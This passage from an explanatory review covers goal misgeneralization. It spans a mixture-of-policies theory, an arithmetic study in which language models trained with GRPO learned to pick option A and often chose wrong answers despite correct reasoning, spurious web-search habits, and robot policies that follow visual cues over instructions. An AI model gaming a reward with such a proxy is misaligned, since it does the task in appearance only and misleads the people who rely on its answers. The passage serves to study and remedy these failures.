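### How a head start can grow

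If a pretrained model does go on to train with an ambiguous reward, a result by Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, suggests how pretraining could settle the outcome. They treat a model as a mixture of fixed policies and let training change only how often it uses each one. Policy $i$ has probability $w_i=e^{\eta_i}/\sum_j e^{\eta_j}$ and average training reward $r_i$, and the model's average reward is $\bar r=\sum_i w_i r_i$. Gradient ascent on $\bar r$ changes each $\eta_i$ at the rate $w_i(r_i-\bar r)$. If a goal policy $G$ and a proxy policy $P$ both earn the maximum reward $r^*$, then

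$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{w_G}{w_P}=(w_G-w_P)(r^*-\bar r).$$

As long as some other policy keeps the average below $r^*$, whichever of the two starts out more likely pulls further ahead.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a pretrained model initially seeks the coin in 40% of runs, heads for the right end in 20% and earns no reward in the remaining 40%. By the time 98% of runs earn the reward, the equation gives 84% coin-seeking and 14% heading for the right end. The ratio between the two policies has grown from 2:1 to 6:1, although both earned the same reward throughout. If their initial shares were reversed, heading for the right end would gain the same 6:1 lead.

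In this model, pretraining can determine which goal the agent learns by making one behaviour more common at the start, without adding any information to the reward. It could favour the coin if the pretrained model already tends to approach objects that look valuable. But the theorem assumes that the policies themselves never change, whereas real training also builds new behaviour.

Barzdukas and colleagues showed that a language model can behave like such a mixture. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B to answer as either "Alice", who answered questions marked A and refused those marked B, or "Bob", who did the opposite. After reinforcement learning only on questions marked A, the model almost always answered as Alice. Accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on questions marked A and fell from 40% to zero on those marked B, though the underlying questions were the same. Alice earned more reward than Bob during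 training, so the experiment doesn't test what happens when two policies are equally rewarded.

### The closest experiments to a maze version

No study published by early December 2026 appears to have trained a language model in mazes where a goal and a proxy coincide, then tested it in mazes where they differ. Language models can learn to solve mazes. In *AlphaMaze* (Dao and Vu, 2025), a model reached 86% accuracy after supervised training on text descriptions of mazes and 93% after reinforcement learning. But these mazes test whether the model can reach a target, not which target it has learned to pursue.

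A version that moves the target would have to keep the difficulty constant. In *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* (2026), a language model fine-tuned on 5-by-5 mazes found the right path in 81% of new 5-by-5 mazes but only 9% of 9-by-9 mazes. Moving the target further away could cause a similar drop even if the model's goal stayed the same.

The nearest substitute uses multiple-choice arithmetic. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar, 2026) trained ten language models with GRPO on questions where the correct answer was always option A. Solving the problem and choosing A therefore earned the same reward, much as getting the coin and reaching the right end of the level do when CoinRun always puts the coin there. As a control, the study trained the same models on the same questions with the options shuffled.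 It then tested all of them on 135 new questions with shuffled options.

Many of the models learned to choose A. Qwen2.5-1.5B chose it on about 99% of the test questions and got 26% right, compared with 67% after training on shuffled options. Larger Qwen2.5 models mostly kept solving the problems. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, because Llama 3.1-8B chose A 94% of the time. The first stage of training may have encouraged choosing A, since it rewarded answers that were just a letter and gave the models no room to write out a calculation.

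The models retained at least some ability to calculate. In 66% of its answers, Qwen2.5-3B reasoned its way to the right solution and then chose the wrong option, according to a language model acting as judge. After training on shuffled options, the figure was 6%. A stricter check, which counts only cases where the reasoning ends with the correct number, gives 19% and 0%. Mishra and colleagues see the same combination of intact skill and wrong goal in the CoinRun agent.

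All of these models were pretrained, and every question made the intended task plain, yet several of them still learned the proxy. Stating the goal in the prompt is evidently weak protection against this if the model then trains on a reward that also fits a simpler goal. The InstructRL agents on CoinRun, which also had a correct instruction, suggest the same. The arithmetic study can't show whether pretraining helped the models that kept solving the problems, because it didn't compare them with models trained from scratch, which would have been unable to do the arithmetic.

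Pretraining can also make a model more likely to rely on a proxy. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model that could search the web or run Python code on an equal mix of factual questions and maths problems. In separate training runs, they attached different irrelevant tags to all the factual questions, where searching is useful. They then added the same tags to maths problems. With a tag resembling a web index entry, the model searched on 40.1% of problems in one maths test, compared with 0.9% without the tag.

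The effect depended on what the tag meant. Tags that looked like computer code raised searches by at most 3.5 percentage points, even though they accompanied the factual questions just as reliably. The model had presumably learned from its pretraining text that index entries relate to searching. The effect also depended on the model's competence. The model improved steadily at the factual questions but hardly at the maths, and tags attached to the maths problems in training produced no comparable habit of running code.

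Yang and colleagues removed almost all of the unnecessary searches by using another language model, GPT-5 Nano, as a judge. It assessed every tool call during training, and the agent lost half a point for each call the judge found unnecessary. With the web-index tag present, the search rate in the same maths test fell from 40.1% to 0.2%. No maths problem carried the tag in training, so this judge, unlike GPT-4 in the maze study, worked without examples in which the cue and the goal didn't coincide. The penalty probably worked because it also applied to searches on ordinary maths problems, which taught the agent to decide whether to search based on the type of problem.

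## Tests that set a visual cue against the instruction in robot policies

Vision-language-action models are robot policies built on pretrained image-text models. They learn from demonstrations paired with written instructions, but the demonstrations often contain another clue to the task, such as the camera angle or the objects on the table. Several groups have run tests similar to the displaced-coin test, in which they pair each instruction with its own visual cue in training and swap the cues in testing. Most of the policies carry out the task that was paired with the cue in training.

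### When the scene gives away the task

A policy may not learn to use its instruction if it can infer the task from the scene. *LangForce* (Lian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured how well a policy performs when trained without instructions. On 24 tasks from the RoboCasa benchmark, it succeeded 44.6% of the time, compared with 47.8% for a policy that received instructions. The gap was also small on three of the four parts of LIBERO, where each scene is paired with only one task. On the fourth part, LIBERO-Goal, the same scene is used for several tasks, and the policy without instructions succeeded only 9.8% of the time, compared with 97.4% for the policy that received them.

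Lian and colleagues explain this with an inequality:

$$I(\ell;a\mid v)\le H(\ell\mid v).$$

The left side measures how much the instruction $\ell$ and the action $a$ reveal about each other once the view $v$ is known. The right side measures how uncertain the instruction still is given the view. If each view appears with only one instruction, the right side is zero, so the left side is too, and the instruction explains nothing about the demonstrated actions that the view doesn't already explain. CoinRun training has a similar ambiguity because the coin is always at the end of the level, so the reward doesn't distinguish getting the coin from reaching the end.

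These scores show that the instruction was unnecessary, but a policy trained with instructions may still use them. In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) removed the instruction from trained policies. Average success on LIBERO fell from 97.1% to 69.1% for OpenVLA-OFT, from 96.9% to 51.7% for π0.5, and from 94.2% to 18.5% for π0. π0 evidently relied on its instructions much more than the others, though the unfamiliar empty input may have caused part of each drop.

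### Crossed pairs of task and cue

The most thorough test of such cues is by Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*. They call the task named by the instruction $T$, the visual information needed to carry it out $U$, an irrelevant visual cue $Z$ and the action $A$. In training, $T$ and $Z$ go together, so each carries information about the other: $I_{\rm train}(T;Z)>0$. The intended policy and the shortcut policy are

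$$\pi_{\rm intended}(A\mid U,T)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\pi_{\rm shortcut}(A\mid U,Z).$$

The shortcut policy follows the visual cue instead of the instruction. Training uses the pairs $(T_A,Z_A)$ and $(T_B,Z_B)$, and testing swaps the cues to give $(T_A,Z_B)$ and $(T_B,Z_A)$. Every episode with a swapped cue is therefore a distinguishing level.

The shortcut rate is the share of crossed episodes in which the policy attempts the task associated with the cue. An episode can't count as both a shortcut and a success, so subtracting both rates from 100% gives the share of episodes in which the policy failed without taking the shortcut.

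Gerigk and colleagues took the simulated set-up for their main test from *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025). In both tasks, a robot arm has to put a bowl on a plate. The tasks differ in where the bowl starts, and each has its own camera angle during training. A policy counts as taking the shortcut if its gripper first closes nearer to the bowl's starting place in the other task. Xing and colleagues' version has only one bowl in the scene, so a policy that follows the camera angle reaches for a place with no bowl.

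The table shows averages over three training runs with the largest difference in camera angle. The last column is what remains after subtracting successes and shortcuts.

| Policy | Success, familiar pairs | Success, crossed pairs | Shortcut rate | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 70% | 0% | 99% | 1% |
| π0.5 | 66% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| MiniVLA | 50% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| SmolVLA-V1 | 37% | 4% | 45% | 51% |
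| SmolVLA-VLM | 34% | 4% | 17% | 79% |
| SmolVLA | 62% | 10% | 0% | 90% |

π0, π0.5 and MiniVLA followed the camera angle almost without exception. SmolVLA, a much smaller model than π0, never did. But it completed the requested task in only 10% of crossed episodes, so a shortcut rate of zero is no proof that a policy follows instructions. A success rate alone would have hidden the difference between SmolVLA and π0, since both are low.

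### Backbone or robot pretraining

Gerigk and colleagues built four variants to find out where the difference comes from. SmolVLA-V1 uses an older version of SmolVLA's image-text model. SmolVLA-VLM keeps the current version but starts the action expert, the network that produces the movements, from random weights instead of weights pretrained on robot data. The other two use PaliGemma, the image-text model inside π0, and Qwen2.5-VL. The PaliGemma variant was the most prone to shortcuts. Qwen2.5-VL has the best average benchmark scores of the image-text models tested, but its variant had low success and a high shortcut rate. Gerigk and colleagues conclude that the pretrained backbone and the robot pretraining both matter, and that general ability doesn't predict which policies take shortcuts.

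The evidence that the backbone makes a difference is weaker than it looks in the table. The shortcut rates of SmolVLA-V1 and SmolVLA-VLM have standard deviations of 26 and 28 points over three runs, so the gap between them could be due to chance. If one run took the shortcut half the time and the other two never did, the average would be 17%, with about the same spread.

A second experiment points more clearly to robot pretraining. In the RoboTwin simulator, a robot had to place a cube on a blue mat to its left or a red mat to its right. The background was brown in all left-hand demonstrations and white in all right-hand ones. When the backgrounds were swapped, SmolVLA-V1 and SmolVLA-VLM both had a shortcut rate of 100% despite their different backbones, while SmolVLA's was zero. SmolVLA and SmolVLA-VLM share a backbone, so pretraining on robot data must account for the difference between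 them. But it did not make SmolVLA follow the instruction. SmolVLA's success rate fell from 98% with familiar backgrounds to 5% with swapped ones.

The size of the cue matters too. On a physical robot, the task was to put a cup on the left or the right, and in the demonstrations the cup's colour indicated the side. When tests reversed this pairing, SmolVLA took no shortcuts and succeeded in 77.5% of 40 trials, while SmolVLA-V1 took the shortcut in 17.5%. Gerigk and colleagues then added a blue towel to the background of the left-hand demonstrations. SmolVLA's shortcut rate rose to 27.5% and SmolVLA-V1's to 100%. Each figure comes from a single trained policy, but the jump for SmolVLA-V1 is too large to be noise in the trials. The jump is also expected from the linear example with a coin signal and a position signal, where the stronger of two equally reliable signals determines the behaviour.

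### Where the cue takes over

To see this conflict inside the network, Gerigk and colleagues looked at the action tokens, the positions in the network where it computes the next movements. Let $h(x)$ be their average activity in the final layer for a crossed input $x$. Let $c_{\rm task}$ be the average activity for the training pair with the same instruction, and $c_{\rm cue}$ that for the training pair with the same cue. The action margin is

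$$m(x)=\frac{\lVert h(x)-c_{\rm task}\rVert_2-\lVert h(x)-c_{\rm cue}\rVert_2}{\lVert c_{\rm task}-c_{\rm cue}\rVert_2}.$$

This measure lies between −1 and 1, and a positive value means the network's state looks more like the cue's task than the requested one. Gerigk and colleagues measured it on the first image of each episode, before the robot had moved. Over 21 combinations of policy and camera difference, ranking the policies by this measure gave much the same order as ranking them by shortcut rate (Kendall's $\tau_b=0.83$, where 1 is perfect agreement).

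They then stopped the action tokens from reading one source of information in one layer at a time, and recorded how the margin changed. In π0, SmolVLA-V1 and SmolVLA, the images pushed the state towards the cue in the early layers, so all three networks had picked up the cue, even though SmolVLA didn't act on it. In SmolVLA, later layers used the instruction to pull the state back towards the requested task. In the other two policies, which were prone to shortcuts, this correction was weak or even went the wrong way.

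### A remedy that makes the cue unreliable

Gerigk and colleagues' remedy, task scrubbing, trains a small classifier alongside the policy. The classifier tries to recognize the task from the encoded image, and the total loss is

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\rm action}+w\,\mathcal L_{\rm task},$$

where $\mathcal L_{\rm task}$ is the classifier's error. The classifier learns to reduce this error, but the training algorithm reverses the gradient before it reaches the visual part of the policy, which therefore changes so as to increase it. As a result, the visual signs of the task keep shifting during training, and the instruction becomes the steadier guide.

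In the camera test, π0's shortcut rate fell from 99% to zero, and its success on crossed pairs rose from zero to 48%. Its success on familiar pairs barely changed (70% before, 69% after). Better perception or general skill can't produce that pattern, so this is good evidence that a different signal now controlled the arm. SmolVLA's success on crossed pairs rose from 10% to 73%, but its success on familiar pairs also rose, from 62% to 74%, so some of the gain on crossed pairs may come from better general skill. Scrubbing was less reliable for π0.5. It failed in one of three runs, and average success on familiar pairs dropped from 66% to 45%.

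Scrubbing doesn't erase the cue, since classifiers trained afterwards could still identify the task from the image features. Making the policy attend less to images isn't enough to prevent the shortcut either. When Gerigk and colleagues penalized attention to images, the instruction accounted for over 90% of the measured influence on the action tokens, but π0 still took the shortcut in 68% of crossed episodes and π0.5 in 79%.

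The remedy also adds information that the demonstrations lack. It needs task labels, and it reflects the designers' decision that the image should not determine the task. Although the policies never trained on crossed pairs, Gerigk and colleagues set $w$ separately for each policy by checking its performance on those pairs in one run. They acknowledge that they have no reliable way to choose $w$ from familiar pairs alone.

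Xing and colleagues changed the training data instead. They fine-tuned π0 on a physical arm with two objects, each filmed from a different viewpoint, and scored the policy's reliance on viewpoint at 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both viewpoints, reduced the score to zero and raised success from 20% to 75% when the original objects' viewpoints were swapped. As with the few randomly placed coins in CoinRun, a little data that broke the correlation was enough, even though the original objects still appeared from only one viewpoint each in training.

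One remedy uses a pretrained encoder. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a video encoder to give the same output when the viewpoint, background or image quality changes. They then trained a robot policy to predict both the expert's actions and this encoder's output for the next few frames. In the camera test, the policy succeeded on 44% of crossed pairs and had a shortcut score of 0.06. When an ordinary video encoder provided the target, with the same policy design and the same extra data, success was zero and the shortcut score was 0.65. The choice of pretrained encoder therefore changed which cue the policy followed. But the encoder had been trained to ignore viewpoint, which was the visual cue in this test, and the policy used its output as a training target,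 not as visual input.

### Familiar objects against newly requested ones

A camera angle is an artificial cue, but in ordinary demonstrations the object that the robot has always picked up in a scene can also act as a cue. Fang and colleagues kept the LIBERO scenes but asked for 50 other tasks that were possible in them. They recorded how often the gripper touched the requested object and how often it touched the object from the original task. They also recorded how often the robot completed the requested task and how often it completed the original one.

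| Policy | Touches requested object | Touches familiar object | Completes requested task | Completes familiar task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 83.6% | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 28.8% | 63.0% | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 30.8% | 65.6% | 13.2% | 60.9% |

All three policies completed the old task far more often than the new one, which looks like goal misgeneralization. A gripper can touch both objects in one episode, so the same episode can count toward both touching rates.

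The low success on new tasks could also mean that the policies didn't know how to do them. To check, Fang and colleagues removed the familiar object from the 15 scenes of one part of the test. π0.5 then completed the requested task 54.4% of the time instead of 24.4%, so the familiar object had caused many of its failures. OpenVLA-OFT improved from 1.1% to only 14.4%, so its failures probably also reflect a lack of ability, at least on these tasks. This control serves the same purpose as training an agent on randomly placed coins in CoinRun.

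A robot policy can encode which object an instruction names and still go for a different one. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested four policies in familiar simulated scenes but changed the instruction to name a different visible object. The policies still headed for the original object in 86.5% to 98.3% of trials, even though simple classifiers could identify the newly named object from their internal activity with high accuracy. Two of the four were world-action models, which also learn to predict how the scene will change, and this extra training didn't prevent the failure.

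### Shortcuts that run through the instruction

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Seeing Is Not Reaching* that an instruction can itself trigger a shortcut, whereas the tests so far treat only the image as a risk. In LIBERO's training scenes, each named object is always in the same place, so a policy can learn to treat "the milk" as a location on the table.

The first test swapped the requested object with another and left the instruction unchanged. This is the closest robot equivalent of CoinRun's displaced coin, with the object's usual spot as the proxy. Five of six policies first closed the gripper at the usual spot in 796 of 800 episodes and never on the requested object. The sixth, π0.5, reached the moved object in 42 of 200 episodes.

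A policy that goes to the target's training position could be following either the scene or the instruction. Zhang and colleagues separated the two by keeping the scene the same and naming a different object in it, one that had stood elsewhere in its own training scenes. OpenVLA-OFT and TurboVLA always went to the position associated with the scene in training, and SmolVLA did so in 167 of 200 episodes. π0 went to the newly named object's training position in 197 of 200 episodes, and π0.5 did so in 157. The instruction therefore affected where π0 and π0.5 went, but they usually went to where the named object had been in training instead of where it was now.

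The policies rank in nearly the reverse order from the camera test. SmolVLA never followed the visual cue in that test but mostly follows the scene here, while π0 almost always followed the cue there and never follows the scene here. The two studies used different fine-tuning demonstrations and different cues, and either difference could explain the reversal. A low shortcut rate in one test is therefore not a general property of a policy or its backbone.

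Zhang and colleagues traced both tendencies inside π0.5, where the instruction reaches the action tokens both directly and through the parts of the network that represent the image. They tested the policy in 200 episodes with a moved object, blocking each route in turn. By a stricter count, the unaltered policy reached the object in 29 episodes. It reached the object in none when the route through the image was blocked, and in 64 when the direct route was blocked. The two routes had always favored the same action in training, and in the original scenes the policy still reached the object in 199 of 200 episodes without the direct route.

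This led to a correction that requires no training. π0.5 produces a movement by refining random noise in small steps, and $v$ is the change it predicts at each step. If $v_g$ is the part of $v$ that comes through the image and $v_d$ the part that comes directly from the instruction, the corrected step is

$$\tilde v=v+a\,v_g-b\,v_d,\qquad a=5,\ b=1.$$

A correction that left π0.5's weights unchanged raised its success from 16.6% to 40.8% on ten tasks with moved objects. Many of the policy's failures therefore seem to count as goal misgeneralization even under the narrower definition of Shah and colleagues. Other failures don't, such as those with a bottle of barbecue sauce, where the policy's attention showed little sign of connecting the name with the object and the correction didn't help.

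Strengthening the whole instruction can make a policy worse at reaching the requested object. In Fang and colleagues' own tests, their method for strengthening the instruction raised the rate at which π0.5 touched the requested object from 30.8% to 40.5%. But when Zhang and colleagues tested the method on objects that had been moved, the policy reached a can of soup in 5 of 50 episodes, compared with 21 without it, mostly because the policy went to the soup's old spot more often.

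Zhang and colleagues also examined what the policies retained from their original pretraining. π0 and π0.5 both started from PaliGemma, in which attention from an object's name follows the object when it moves. π0 had already lost this link after general robot training, before any training on LIBERO, while π0.5 still had it. Whether a pretrained model's knowledge can influence the goal therefore depends on later training.

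### Differences from the coin test

These studies extend the evidence from small game agents to large pretrained models, some of which run physical robots. They also show what a policy did when it failed, which a success rate can't show. In *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding* (2026), success fell from 44% to 0% when known objects appeared in regions of the table where training had never placed them. That drop could in principle come from a wrong goal or from lost skill, but the policies still made coherent grasps while increasingly failing to select the right object.

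The robot policies learn by imitation rather than from reward, so they don't form an early habit like running right, which brings a CoinRun agent its first coins. Most of them have also practised both of the competing tasks. A policy that follows the cue is then choosing the wrong one of two skills it knows, whereas a CoinRun agent may never have learned to go after a coin anywhere but at the end of a level.

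The largest difference from InstructRL's CoinRun test is that the instructions giving these policies their goals change from task to task in training, while InstructRL's instruction stayed the same. The robot results show that varying the instruction is not enough to make a policy follow it if the scene varies with it.

Most of the robot studies don't include a policy trained from scratch. Xing and colleagues included one, a purely visual policy that received no instructions, and it took the camera shortcut, as the pretrained π0 did. But they deliberately used different settings for each policy, so their scores can't be compared to tell which was more prone to the shortcut. *VLM4VLA* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared policies with and without a pretrained image-text model under matched conditions and found that pretraining consistently raised success. But it used ordinary benchmarks,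 where a policy that follows the scene can score as well as one that follows the instruction.
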